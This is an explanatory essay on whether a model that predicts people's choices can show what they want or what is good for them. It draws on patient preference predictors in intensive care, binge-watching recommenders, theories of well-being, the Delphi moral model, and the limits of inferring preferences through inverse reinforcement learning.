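# Predicting versus preferring: whether a predictor of what people want can tell us what they ought to want

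## What is the difference between predicting a preference and endorsing it?

A preference predictor is a model that forecasts which option a person would pick. Streaming services use such models to choose the next episode, and medical ethicists have debated for more than a decade whether to use them for patients who are too ill to say what treatment they want. To endorse a preference is to stand behind it as one's own, or to judge that it is a good one to have. A correct forecast does not settle the question of endorsement, and much of the dispute over these models concerns what, if anything, justifies basing a decision on the forecast.

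Suppose a 71-year-old woman is sedated in intensive care after a severe stroke. She is on a ventilator, with a tube running from her mouth into her windpipe. Doctors prefer not to leave that tube in for weeks, so they propose a tracheostomy, in which a surgeon makes an opening in the front of the neck and puts the breathing tube there instead. She has left no instructions. The hospital has a model that forecasts treatment choices, and it predicts that she would refuse. Her daughter, who has to decide for her, thinks she would accept.

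"She would want it refused" sounds like one claim. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, pointed out how little a sentence of the form "A wants to X" conveys on its own. It can be true of someone who does not know she has the desire, who believes she lacks it, or who also wants the opposite. In the hospital the sentence can mean any of these:

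1. She would have said no if someone had asked her.
2. She preferred not to have the tracheostomy.
3. She would stand by that preference on reflection.
4. Refusing is good for her, or is what her doctors and her daughter ought to do.

People tend to argue down this list of claims, from a forecast of her answer to an instruction about her treatment. The model's output bears directly only on the first claim, because it forecasts a stated choice, the option a person picks or says they would pick when asked. The third claim concerns her considered preference, which is what she would want after adequate information and reflection. Reaching the last claim requires a bridge principle, a premise that leads from a fact about what someone wants to a claim about what is good or ought to be done.

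Once we separate the claims, the daughter and the model may not disagree. Perhaps her mother says no to most things at first but agrees once someone explains them. If so, the model is right that her mother would have said no, and the daughter is right that her mother would have agreed after an explanation.

### A correct forecast of a late night

At eleven on a Tuesday night a streaming service predicts that a subscriber will start a new series and watch five episodes. He does, and switches off after three in the morning. The prediction was accurate as a forecast of his behaviour.

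A viewer still watching a series at two in the morning may never have wanted the last three episodes. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model this kind of viewer mathematically as having an impulsive part and a forward-looking part. If an item appeals to the impulsive part, the user automatically continues to the next one. Otherwise, the forward-looking part decides whether to stay. Once the forward-looking part has had enough, each further episode adds nothing and takes time he could have spent asleep. A long session can therefore bring very little benefit, and a platform that treats viewing time as a measure of satisfaction will serve more of what kept him up.

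But Kleinberg and colleagues make a judgement in that model when they count the forward-looking part's preferences as the person's actual ones. They allow that one might instead credit him with two inconsistent sets of preferences. In that case he, or part of him, did want the fifth episode, and the question is whether he would stand by wanting it.

Suppose he wanted to watch all five episodes and enjoyed them. Many people in his position have second thoughts afterwards, but many don't. One participant in the interviews behind *Exploring experiences of binge-watching and perceived addictiveness among binge-watchers* described binge-watching close to exams and being self-critical about not studying. Of the 331 people who answered the question in *Binge Watching during COVID-19*, 43.5% said they never felt bad afterwards, and about 15% said they often or always did. Either kind of viewer could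 have watched the same five episodes, so we can't tell from a record of what he watched whether he had second thoughts.

Feeling bad about a choice is only a rough sign that someone doesn't endorse the preference behind it. *Binge-watching Uncovered* defines regret, following the psychologists Zeelenberg and Pieters, as the emotion people have when they realise or imagine that things would now be better if they had decided differently. A man who binge-watches a series and then sleeps through his alarm can regret his evening in that sense and still see nothing wrong with having wanted it.

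Whether a person endorses a preference on reflection also depends on when they reflect. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), which deals with AI systems whose users' preferences change as they interact, defines reflective endorsement as how much a person still supports a course of events when judging it by the preferences they hold at the end. The score is D(τ; θ_T), where τ is the course of events and θ_T is the person's preferences at time T. Somebody has to choose T. The viewer may reject the whole night at seven the next morning, but ten years later he may remember it as the night he found his favourite series.

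Suppose a man prefers staying up to watch a series, and would endorse that preference whenever he was asked. He knows how short nights affect him, has thought about it, and would still rather have the series than the sleep. Staying up might still be bad for him, depending on what makes a life go well, which philosophers disagree about. Even if it is good for him, it may still be wrong, because he has promised to drive a neighbour to hospital at six.

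Designers of recommender systems often skip over these gaps. Their systems learn to predict clicks and views, on the assumption that behaviour is a useful proxy for what users "want, need or value", as *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) puts it. Wanting, needing and valuing are different points in the chain, so the viewer's five episodes could be good evidence of one and poor evidence of the others.

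The same problems could arise with the woman in intensive care. She might have said no to a doctor with a form just to end the conversation. She might have had a real aversion to the tube because she thought it was permanent and that she would never speak again. A tracheostomy can be temporary, and some patients can talk with a valve fitted, so the facts might have changed her mind. Or she might have kept refusing however much anyone explained, which would still leave open whether refusing was best for her.

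A person may also have no preference at all before being asked, a possibility the viewer's case obscures. Few healthy people, for example, have a view on tracheostomies. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp, 2026) reports the criticism that preferences often do not exist in advance and may form only in the situation itself. If so, a model could perfectly predict someone's answer even though they had no preference until the question came up.

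### Whose endorsement?

Frankfurt explains endorsement by distinguishing first-order desires, which are ordinary desires to do something, from second-order desires, which are about which desires to have. Sometimes people want a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act. Frankfurt describes an addict who wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and who wants the desire to refrain to win, but who always takes the drug. Someone who predicted that he would take it would be right every time but would miss which desire he endorsed.

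In his later lectures, *Taking Ourselves Seriously*, Frankfurt (2005) rejected some philosophers' view that any desire gives a person at least a weak reason to satisfy it. He argued that a bare desire gives a person "a problem", namely whether to accept the desire as his own or disown it. A person can accept a desire without approving of it, in "weary resignation", as the viewer might accept his late nights. It is debatable whether second-order desires deserve this much authority. Pomona College course notes on the 1971 essay include the question of why one should stop at the second order rather than go on to a third or fourth. The philosopher Gary Watson argued in 1975 that what counts is what a person values, which may differ from what they want to want.

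Other people can also endorse a person's preference, by judging that it is a good one to have or to act on. They don't need to know the person's second-order desires to do this, but they do need a standard, which may come from their own habits. In the binge-watching interviews, relatives who did not binge-watch generally thought it a poor use of time, while relatives who did talked over the plots. *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2025) describes the same difficulty in economic policy. Leaving people to their choices does little about their mistakes, but nudging them towards better choices requires assumptions about what is good for everybody.

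A patient's own endorsement of a choice can differ from someone else's. The daughter may be certain that her mother would stand by a refusal and still think it a terrible mistake. A doctor may find refusal sensible in the circumstances but doubt that this patient would have stuck to it. The model's forecast that the patient would refuse establishes neither that she would stand by the refusal nor that it is sensible. But Sharadin, in *Predicting and Preferring*, likens models of patients' preferences to the engines that pick the next song or film, and says that in effect they recommend medical content. If the ward staff treat "would refuse" as a recommendation, they have endorsed the refusal themselves, perhaps without noticing.

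### Deciding for a patient who cannot decide

In medical terms, the woman is an incapacitated patient, meaning that she currently lacks the ability to make this decision. Capacity is a clinical standard that applies to "a particular decision at a particular point in time", whereas competence is a legal standard that covers all decisions (Chaet, 2019). Someone may be unable to weigh up surgery but still able to say who should visit. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) cites studies in which a quarter to a third of hospitalised adults lacked capacity when key decisions had to be made.

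An advance directive, a record of treatment wishes that a person makes while still able to decide, would have helped her doctors. The American Medical Association's *Advance Directives* (2022) counts oral directives as well as written ones. Some directives only name someone to make the decisions, while others give instructions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* gives two opposing examples of instructions, one asking doctors not to prolong life in a persistent vegetative state and the other beginning "I am a fighter". Many patients have no directive, and Funer and Hempeler add that existing ones are often too vague for the decision at hand.

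That leaves the daughter as surrogate, the person who decides for an incapacitated patient. Under the AMA's guidance, *Decisions for Adult Patients Who Lack Capacity*, doctors turn first to the person the patient appointed, and otherwise to a relative or someone else close to the patient. *Shared Decision-Making for Patients with Stroke in Neurocritical Care* summarises interviews that Lank and colleagues held with 42 relatives who acted as surrogates after strokes. Most had discussed the patient's wishes at some point, but they had trouble applying the values they knew about to the specific decision. A daughter may know that her mother valued her independence and still not know whether that means accepting or refusing a breathing tube.

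Surrogates decide for patients by two standards. Under substituted judgment, the surrogate decides as the patient would have decided. The AMA says this judgment should draw on any recorded preferences and on the patient's views about how life should be lived and her attitudes to sickness, suffering and certain procedures. Under best interests, the decision-maker chooses what is best for the patient overall, considering factors such as pain, likely benefit and quality of life. In the orthodox order of priority, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an advance directive comes first, then substituted judgment based on the patient's past decisions and values, and finally best interests if that evidence is missing or the patient has never been able to decide.

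Wilkinson and colleagues separate substituted judgment into a counterfactual question, what the patient would have decided, and a normative claim, that the ethical choice is to do the same. These are the first and last steps of the four-step chain. This statement of the standard doesn't require anyone to ask whether she had formed a preference beforehand or would have stood by it later, although a surrogate who follows the AMA's list will probably come across both questions. The best-interests standard starts with what is good for her, but it also has to consider her preferences, because on any reasonable theory getting what one values is a large part of what is good for a person. So a forecast of her preferences might serve as evidence under either standard, for different reasons.

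A patient preference predictor (PPP) uses data about similar people to predict which treatment a patient would choose. Rid and Wendler proposed it as an aid to surrogates and clinicians in *Use of a Patient Preference Predictor to Help Make Medical Decisions* (2014). A personalised predictor (P4) would instead use the patient's own records, writings or answers, usually with a language model.

The prediction about the patient can't be checked the next morning, as the viewer's could. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) explain why in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*. There may be no record of what she thought, and she cannot answer now. If doctors withhold treatment and she dies, she never will. If she recovers, what she says then may differ from what she would have said before the stroke. Even the claim about what she would choose therefore rests on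 indirect evidence, so the first question is how accurately relatives and models can predict patients' choices.

The links below raise other questions. One is whether her answer would have shown what she preferred. That depends on whether even a perfect predictor of choices could reveal what a person wants, and on whether predicting a preference can change it. Another is whether she would stand by the preference, which brings back the problem of whether a forecast of someone's future preferences should guide them now. A third is what a prediction should aim at for a patient in her state, since her likely answer, her earlier preference and her considered preference may all differ.

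The step from prediction to "ought" needs to be tested against both her autonomy and her good. If acting on a correct prediction respects her autonomy, doctors might have reason to follow her refusal even if it was bad for her. Someone must then decide how much weight the prediction should carry against everything else they know. As for her good, the question is when wanting something makes it good for the person who wants it.

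## When does the fact that someone wants something make it good for them?

Suppose the hospital's model correctly predicts that the woman in intensive care would refuse the tracheostomy. Her doctors can't deduce from this alone that going without it is good for her, or that they ought not to operate. They also need a bridge principle that connects what she wants to what is good for her or to what they ought to do, and a more accurate prediction won't provide one.

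Hume, in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), noticed that writers on morals often skip this step. They begin with the existence of God or observations about human affairs, using "is" and "is not", and then suddenly every sentence has an "ought" in it. Because the "ought" expresses "some new relation or affirmation", Hume asked them to explain and justify the change. Scholars disagree about how much more he meant. The stroke case depends only on the logical point that no number of premises about what people do entails a conclusion about what the doctors ought to do. A model that was right about every patient in the country would only give the doctors more premises of the same kind.

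John Stuart Mill's *Utilitarianism* (1863) contains the best-known attempt to infer what is desirable from what people desire. Mill wrote that the only proof that an object is visible is that people see it, and the only proof that a sound is audible is that people hear it. In the same way, he argued, the "sole evidence" that something is desirable is that people desire it.

G. E. Moore attacked this argument in *Hedonism*, a chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903). He argued that "visible" means able to be seen, but "desirable" means what people ought to desire, just as "detestable" means what they ought to detest. People can have bad desires, so the fact that they desire something doesn't show that it is desirable in this sense. Moore accused Mill of the "naturalistic fallacy", by which he meant defining "good" as some natural property, such as being desired.

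Moore took Mill to be defining the good as the desired. But Mill began the chapter by denying that claims about ultimate ends can be proved in the ordinary sense, and he used the word "evidence". On a more charitable reading, people's desires are evidence of what is good as a witness's report is evidence of a burglary. The report may be reliable, but it doesn't make the burglary happen. This reading is easier to defend, but it gives the doctors less support, because they could treat a predicted refusal only as a clue to what is good for the woman, and the clue might mislead them.

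### The missing premise

The doctors could make their argument valid by adding a line:

1. She would refuse the tracheostomy.
2. If a patient would refuse a treatment, she is better off without it.
3. So she is better off without the tracheostomy.

Line 2 is a bad bridge principle, since people sometimes refuse treatments because they misheard the doctor or are too tired to listen. Philosophers have proposed better ones in theories of well-being, which concern what is ultimately good for a person, not just useful to her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the standard division into hedonist, desire and objective list theories.

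Only desire theories hold that the wanting itself makes a thing good for someone. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, David Sobel (2009) distinguishes between desires grounding what is good for people and desires tracking it. If desires track it, they are evidence of what is good, as on the kinder reading of Mill. If they ground it, then knowing that the woman has the right sort of desire is enough to know that its object is good for her. Much therefore depends on which sort of desire is the right one.

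### Counting the wants she has

The simplest answer is that all of a person's desires count toward what is good for her. Wendell O'Brien calls this the unrestricted actual desire theory. On this theory, a person's life goes better the more desires she has, the stronger they are, and the more of them she satisfies.

But people often want things because they are mistaken about them. Sobel gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and that the marriage would be miserable. He also points out that someone who has never tasted pineapple may benefit from eating it without wanting it. The woman in intensive care may be making a mistake like the first woman's if she wants to avoid the tube because she thinks it is permanent.

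Donald Hubin, whose view Sobel discusses, counts only actual intrinsic desires, meaning what a person in fact wants for its own sake. Perhaps the patient wants to talk to her family for its own sake, and objects to the tube only because she thinks it would stop her. Then her objection doesn't count in itself, and the tracheostomy may help her get what she intrinsically wants. This view handles many of the counterexamples without bringing in an imaginary, better-informed patient. But people can also be wrong about what they want for its own sake, like someone who has always longed to be famous and then finds fame empty.

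Some desires aren't about the person's own good. If the woman would refuse in order to spare her daughter years of caring for her, refusing might be generous and still bad for her. Sobel notes that desire theorists since Mill have excluded some desires to leave room for informed self-sacrifice, but have had difficulty saying which ones to exclude. More information wouldn't remove the problem, since she might make the same sacrifice knowing all the facts. If the model outputs "refuse," we can't tell from that whether she would be refusing for her own sake or her daughter's.

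### What she would want if she knew more

Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), considered a man who wants champagne that he knows will disagree with him. The man foresees the bad effects but doesn't feel them in advance, so foreseeing them does too little to change what he wants. Other desires disappoint people when satisfied, even without side effects. Sidgwick therefore called what a person actually wants only an "apparent good", and suggested that the good is what someone would desire if he had "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of what getting it would be like. The hospital's model predicts what a person wants, and she may have had a very poor idea of the outcome rather than the perfect forecast Sidgwick described.

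The fact that someone never regrets a choice doesn't show that it was good for them. Sidgwick worried about conduct that changes people's desires so thoroughly that they end up content with less, and live "the life of a contented pig". He therefore asked what a person would want now if they accurately foresaw and fully imagined the consequences of every course open to them. Desires that adapt to circumstances also cause trouble when we ask whether a person's future preferences should guide them now.

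Sidgwick thought this definition intelligible and pointed out that it contains only facts, actual or hypothetical, and no judgement of value. But he found it closer to common sense to define a person's good as what he would want if his desires were "in harmony with reason". That phrase adds an "ought" to the definition, and a model can't learn that "ought" from records of what people chose.

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt argued that a desire is rational if it would survive what he called cognitive psychotherapy, a process in which a person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind. He limited these facts to what the science of the person's own day could supply. *Against utilitarianism*, an outline of this debate by the writer Gwern, quotes Don Loeb's complaint that this limit makes what is good for a person depend implausibly on when they live.

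Peter Railton changed the question that we put to the informed person. He aimed to "harden up values" by showing that facts about what is good for someone can be as solid as other facts. In *Facts and Values* (Railton 2003), an essay first published in 1986, he proposes that a person's good is what he would want himself to want, or to pursue, if he considered his present situation while fully and vividly informed and free of errors in reasoning. If A is the actual person and A+ is the informed version, whom philosophers call an ideal advisor, then x is good for A if and only if A+ would want A, in A's circumstances, to want x.

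Under the general definition of value in *Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis 1999), something is a value if and only if we would tend to value it under ideal conditions. *What Would Lewis Do?* (Nolan 2021) explains the terms. To value something is to desire to desire it, and conditions are ideal when people have fully imagined what it would be like. "We" refers to the people who share the disposition, possibly only the speaker. Applying the definition to the stroke patient would require limiting "we" to her, because she might not share a disposition that most people have.

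### When wanting is only evidence

On a hedonist theory, pleasure is good for a person and pain is bad for her, whatever she wants. On an objective list theory, several things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for her even if she doesn't care about them. James Griffin went further and claimed that it is only reasonable to desire what is valuable. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, contrasts this with desire theories and suggests that they appealed to so many philosophers from Hobbes onwards because attempts to find a notion of goodness that doesn't depend on desire kept failing.

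Her refusal could still matter on an objective theory. She knows more than her doctors about which activities she enjoys and how she copes with discomfort, so what she would choose is evidence of how well her life would go, though weaker evidence if she is wrong about the tube. An objective theory's list of goods may also include success in one's own projects, and then what she wants is part of her good as well as evidence of it.

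Each theory gives the hospital's model something different to predict.

| Theory | She is better off without the tracheostomy if and only if … | What the model would have to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Actual desire | going without it satisfies more of what she wants, counting stronger desires for more | everything she wants that the operation would affect, and how strongly |
| Actual intrinsic desire | going without it better serves what she wants for its own sake | her basic aims, and how well each option would serve them |
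| Full information | she would prefer to go without it if she vividly grasped both options and what would follow | her choice after a process that she has never been through |
| Ideal advisor | a fully informed version of her would want her, as she is, to want to go without it | the advice of that informed version |
| Lewis's theory, applied to her alone | she would want to want to go without it, once she had fully imagined both options | her desires about her desires under those conditions |
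| Hedonist or objective list | going without it brings her more of what is good in itself | how her life would go with and without it |

None of these targets is a stated choice. We could learn what is good for her from a perfect forecast of her answer only if her answer matched one of them, and we couldn't tell from the model whether it did. The developers could bring the model's output closer to her considered preference, which is roughly the target in the full-information row, by training it on the choices of people who had received a careful explanation. Whether her considered preference deserves the authority that Sidgwick's successors gave it is disputed.

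### Can one person compare the lives?

Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) argued that the full-information approach is unworkable, and Connie Rosati published a similar argument in 1995. To compare several lives fairly, the informed person has to know what each is like for the person living it. If no description can convey this, she has to live each life herself.

She might live the lives one after another and remember them all, but the memories would change the later lives. Sobel gives the example of a first kiss. Someone who has already experienced many kisses can't find out what a first kiss would be like for someone who has had none. If she instead forgets each life before starting the next, she can never compare all the lives at once. She makes a series of judgements, each from inside one life, and if they conflict we need a rule for combining them. Rosati's version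 of the problem, as Shemmer summarises it, is that a person would have to occupy conflicting points of view at the same time, and taking up one excludes the other.

The problem is worse if a severe stroke would badly impair the woman's speech and thinking. To know what living that way is like, the informed version of her would have to be impaired too, and might then be unable to make the comparison.

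Gwern's outline collects several replies. Anton Tupa doubted that people can tell how good an experience is from knowing what it is like, and thought a judge could assess a life from facts about it. Stephen Campbell proposed comparing lives in pairs and accepting a rough ranking, much as people do with flavours of ice cream. One commenter suggested that if informed versions of a person would disagree about which of two lives to recommend, neither life is better for that person, and that a theory of well-being needn't settle every comparison.

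The most practical reply to Sobel and Rosati is to lower the standard for how well informed the woman must be. Sobel noted in 2009 that Lewis required only accurate imagination, and that Bernard Williams, writing about reasons for action, required only that the person have no false beliefs. The woman's doctors have two or three options to compare, so she would need the facts that bear on those: how long the tube is likely to stay in, whether she could talk, and what help she would need at home. But a preference formed on fewer facts may still rest on a mistake. Sobel continued to regard informed-desire accounts as "the most plausible account on the table".

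### Does the informed person still speak for her?

Giving someone full information changes her, so what she would then want may not be good for her as she is. A fully informed patient would not want a nurse to explain speaking valves, because she would already know about them. It would be a mistake to conclude that an explanation would do the real patient no good. Philosophers call this mistake the conditional fallacy, in which we try to explain a fact about someone by what would be true under other conditions, when those conditions would alter the fact. Shemmer gives the example of an uneducated labourer whose informed self has learned mathematics and loves proving theorems. The informed self would want to tackle a hard problem, but that wish has little to do with what would make the labourer's life go well.

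Railton designed his formula to avoid this problem. As *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) quotes it, the idealized self, A+, tells us what he would want "his non-idealized self A to want" in A's actual circumstances. The informed patient would want the actual patient to get the explanation, and the mathematician needn't want the labourer to take up theorems.

This answers the examples, but Shemmer asks why the advisor's wishes should be good advice. Suppose A+ wants a life of leisure for himself and a life of hard work for A. We would conclude that A+ has a perverse wish to see A suffer, not that hard work is good for A. Requiring the advisor to be benevolent would rule this out, but it would make the theory circular, because being benevolent means aiming at someone's well-being, which is what the theory was supposed to explain.

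Rosati raised a related worry. According to Kurt Norlin's (1995) review of her paper, her premise is that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. A patient who hears what her informed self would want may dismiss it because this person is "not really her". Rosati didn't think the patient and her informed self had to be the same person in the ordinary sense, so long as the informed self addresses the concerns that made the patient seek a better-informed view. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replied that a person's ideals about who to be are among her motivations, so an informed self can start from them. Sarch (2010) rejected Rosati's premise, arguing that none of her five arguments for it succeeds.

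Shemmer's own repair allows advice only if someone the actual person reasonably trusts could, at least in principle, see its justification. For example, an informed self who had undergone a religious conversion that the facts permitted but didn't require could not prescribe conversion for the actual self. This seems the right kind of restriction for a patient, but Shemmer argues that the resulting notion no longer matches what people ordinarily mean by well-being. It also adds a standard for good advice that a model's developers would have to choose, because they couldn't find it in the patient's data. Zhuang (2025) attacks Railton's account in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, while *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* supports the wider family of views.

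### Why correct her wants at all?

David Enoch asked in "Why Idealize?" (2005) what entitles a desire theorist to correct anyone's desires. If you want to know the time, you have reason to charge your watch's battery, because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be right and there would be nothing to fix. Enoch argued that the same is true of desires. If the woman's wanting something is what makes it good for her, her uninformed wants should count as much as her informed ones. And if theorists correct her wants because the corrected ones seem more sensible, they are relying on some other idea of what is good for her.

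Sobel replies that a desire based on a false picture isn't a desire for the thing as it is. A patient who refuses a tube because she wrongly believes it will be permanent and silence her for life is refusing something that nobody has offered. He compares informing people to an ice cream tasting where tasters cleanse their palates between samples so that they taste each flavour as it is. The organisers needn't have any view about which flavour should win. The preferences people form this way needn't feel alien to them either. If you would love butter pecan once you tried it, it suits you even though you don't want it now.

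Enoch responded in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* by asking why some of our responses should count and others not. Sobel's reply seems stronger than Enoch's objection when it comes to correcting how a person pictures her options, but it gives less support to other improvements that theorists build into the ideal self, such as flawless reasoning. Enoch made an exception for philosophers who propose to revise our ordinary idea of value instead of describing it, and Sobel places Brandt, Railton and Lewis in that group.

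Even so, what a person would want if informed may depend on how she is informed. Joe Carlsmith, who has leaned towards a view of this kind, lists indeterminacy among its problems in *On the limits of idealized values*. If the woman would accept after talking to a former patient but refuse after reading the complication rates, there may be no single answer for a model to predict.

Her doctors don't need to resolve all of this dispute. Enoch and Sobel could both prefer an informed refusal to an uninformed one, Enoch because it is better evidence of what is good for her and Sobel because it is closer to what makes something good for her. But a perfect forecast of her informed preference could establish what is good for her only if Sobel is right, because on Enoch's view she could be fully informed and still be mistaken.

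### Good for her, a reason for us, and worth wanting

Even if the doctors established that the tracheostomy would be good for her, they would still have to decide whether to perform it. She might have clearly refused it while she had capacity, which could give them a reason not to operate even if that would be worse for her. Sidgwick similarly argued that calling conduct good leaves open whether it is the greatest good we can achieve in the circumstances.

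Nolan reports that Lewis thought consequentialism, the view that what is right depends on how good the outcomes are, "all wrong as everyday ethics". Lewis also gave weight to loyalty, honour and duty. So someone who accepted his definition of value, and knew exactly what was valuable, might still not know what to do.

Whether she ought to want the tracheostomy is a further question. In Moore's sense, something is desirable if it deserves to be desired. Philosophers now call a desire fitting when its object merits it, as fear is fitting when something is dangerous. If patients who wanted to live with the tube recovered faster, that would be a reason for her to have the desire if she could, but it wouldn't show that life with the tube is worth wanting. Her wish to spare her daughter might be fitting even though acting on it would be bad for the patient herself.

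The ideal-advisor formula can confuse the benefit of wanting something with the benefit of getting it. An informed version of the patient might want her to want the tracheostomy only because hopeful patients do better, and Railton's wording would then seem to count the operation as good for her because wanting it helps her. Lewis's "desiring to desire" has the same weakness. Anyone predicting what a person would want to want, on either account, would also need to check why.

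### Delphi: a forecast in the form of a verdict

Delphi is a language model that takes a description of a situation and returns a moral judgement, such as "It's bad" or "you shouldn't". Jiang and colleagues (*Can Machines Learn Morality?*, 2021) trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgements about everyday situations. They compiled the collection from existing datasets that crowdworkers had labelled, and kept the labels "as is".

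The training method relies on a model of p(j | s), the probability of a judgement j given a situation s. A high probability for "it's bad" means that annotators like those who supplied the training data would probably call the situation bad, but the output doesn't mention them. To infer from their judgement that the situation is bad, we need a bridge principle, perhaps that whatever crowdworkers condemn is wrong, which few people would accept.

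Zeerak Talat and colleagues objected in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) that giving people ethical judgements is itself a normative act, whatever data the judgements are based on. They also pointed out that Delphi's judgements are of different kinds. Its output was "It's bad" for drinking soy milk with a soy allergy and "you shouldn't" for drinking coffee as a Mormon. The soy milk would be bad for the drinker's health, while the coffee breaks a church's rule, and neither is obviously a moral matter. Talat and colleagues also doubted that anyone could say what a representative sample of situations calling for moral judgement would look like.

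Jiang and colleagues answered that Delphi is descriptive, not prescriptive. In a later account in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (2025), they described it as a system trained to predict the moral judgements of US participants.

Delphi's makers also had a more ambitious aim. According to *Apolitical Intelligence?* (2023), an audit of Delphi's answers on divisive US political issues, it was meant to implement John Rawls's "decision procedure" for ethics. But that procedure, which Rawls set out in a 1951 paper, starts from the considered judgements of competent judges, people who are well informed, reasonable and able to sympathise with others. Labels kept "as is" haven't been selected that way. If Delphi's output had read "most of our annotators would say you shouldn't", it would have matched its makers' description, and a Mormon deciding whether to drink coffee could have asked who the annotators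 were.

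## Could a perfect predictor of choices reveal what a person wants?

Suppose the hospital's model always forecasts the patient's answer correctly, whatever the treatment and however a doctor words the question. No such model exists, but imagining one lets us set forecasting errors aside and ask what her doctors could learn about her wants from her choices alone. They could learn a good deal if they made an assumption about how her wants lead to her choices, but they couldn't tell from her choices whether that assumption was true.

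Economists have long inferred what people want from what they choose, an approach called revealed preference. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices, so that economists would no longer have to mention mental states. Most economists didn't go that far, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and a psychological reading of "preference" now seems to dominate. But economists still infer preferences from choices. If a shopper takes pears when she could have had apples, they conclude that she prefers pears. This works if she always picks the option she most prefers, in which case she won't take pears today and apples tomorrow when nothing relevant has changed.

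Computer scientists make a similar inference in inverse reinforcement learning. They watch someone act and estimate a reward function, a score for how much that person wants each outcome. Reddy, Dragan and Levine point out in *Where Do You Think You're Going?* that a central assumption of the method is that the person acts close to optimally. A looser version makes the probability of an action proportional to e^(value of the action), so that people usually pick the better option but sometimes slip at random.

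### A patient who always takes the default

A second hypothetical patient accepts whatever treatment is the default. On one hospital form, surgeons will perform a tracheostomy unless he objects, and on another, they will perform it only if he asks. He signs either form as it stands. Defaults also sway real treatment choices, though seldom this completely. The model predicts his signature every time, but this leaves open whether he wants the operation.

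The random-slips method gives a poor answer. If he sees the two forms equally often, he agrees to the operation half the time, and a method that ignores the forms will imply that he values both options equally. But his choices aren't random, since they depend entirely on the form.

Armstrong and Mindermann's *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) sets out the problem in general. It models a person as a reward function R and a planner p. The reward function gives every action in every situation a score between −1 and 1. The planner, which contains all of the person's good sense, biases and bad habits, turns those scores into a policy π, a complete rule for what the person does in each situation, so p(R) = π. An observer sees only π and has to work out both p and R.

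At least five pairs fit the man who signs everything.

| How he turns wants into choices | What he wants | What would serve him |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the action with the highest score | To go along with the form (1 for accepting the default, 0 for changing it) | Whatever the form proposes |
| Takes the action with the lowest score | To go against the form (−1 for accepting the default, 0 for changing it) | The opposite of what the form proposes |
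| Signs the form as it stands, whatever the scores | Nothing (0 for every action) | Either option equally |
| Signs the form as it stands, whatever the scores | To have the operation | Operating |
| Signs the form as it stands, whatever the scores | To avoid the operation | Not operating |

The first three rows apply the pairs that Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate: a rational planner with reward R, an anti-rational planner with reward −R, and an indifferent planner with zero reward. The last two rows follow from their first theorem, which states that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward. A planner that ignores the reward and always outputs π is enough to prove this. Such a planner is only a mathematical device when applied to most people, but it fairly describes a man who signs anything.

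Watching a person for longer wouldn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows the person's whole policy and so can predict every action perfectly. Other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning are milder. Doubling every reward leaves the order of the person's preferences unchanged, and observers can resolve some others by watching how the person acts in new settings. But if they know nothing about the planner, new settings may only produce more behaviour that is compatible with every reward function.

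Guessing wrong could have serious consequences. A plan's regret is how much worse it does by someone's reward function than the best plan would have done. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem from Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever plan an assistant follows on the person's behalf, there is a reward function for which its regret is at least half the worst possible regret. Since every reward function fits the person's behaviour, the assistant can't rule that one out.

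### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

It is implausible that the patient is anti-rational and always picks what he least wants. When rival explanations fit the same data, scientists tend to prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. One might expect this rule to eliminate the anti-rational explanation.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object. Running a pair's planner on its reward reproduces the policy the pair explains, so no pair can be much simpler than its policy. But a programmer who has the policy can build each degenerate pair by adding a few lines of code. For the rational pair, those lines would score 1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else, then choose the action with the highest score. The degenerate pairs are therefore about as simple as an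 explanation can be.

The anti-rational pair is even harder to rule out. If we start with the most sensible account of a patient's wants and biases, reverse the sign of every want, and have the planner reverse it back, the predicted behaviour is the same, because −p(−R) = p(R). The two minus signs add almost nothing to the program's length, so for every sensible account there is another, nearly as simple, in which the patient wants the opposite of everything.

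The sensible account is probably more complicated than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify how biased the person is, and about what. In anchoring experiments, for example, irrelevant numbers such as the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner would have to include such details. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the sensible account is more complicated, but they cite evidence that people disagree about what is rational, both across and within cultures, and even with their own earlier judgements.

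Their simplicity argument also depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the program for the correct pair was the single character "0", which would make that pair the simplest. But the inventor would already need to know the correct pair.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe the problem as an instance of Hume's gap between "is" and "ought". The comparison is a little loose, because what a man does and what he wants are both facts about him, and the problem of inferring one from the other arises even if nobody asks what he ought to have. But that inference does require a judgement about how people should act. Calling his signature the result of a bias implies that, given what he wants, he should have done something else. Armstrong and Mindermann call such premises "normative assumptions".

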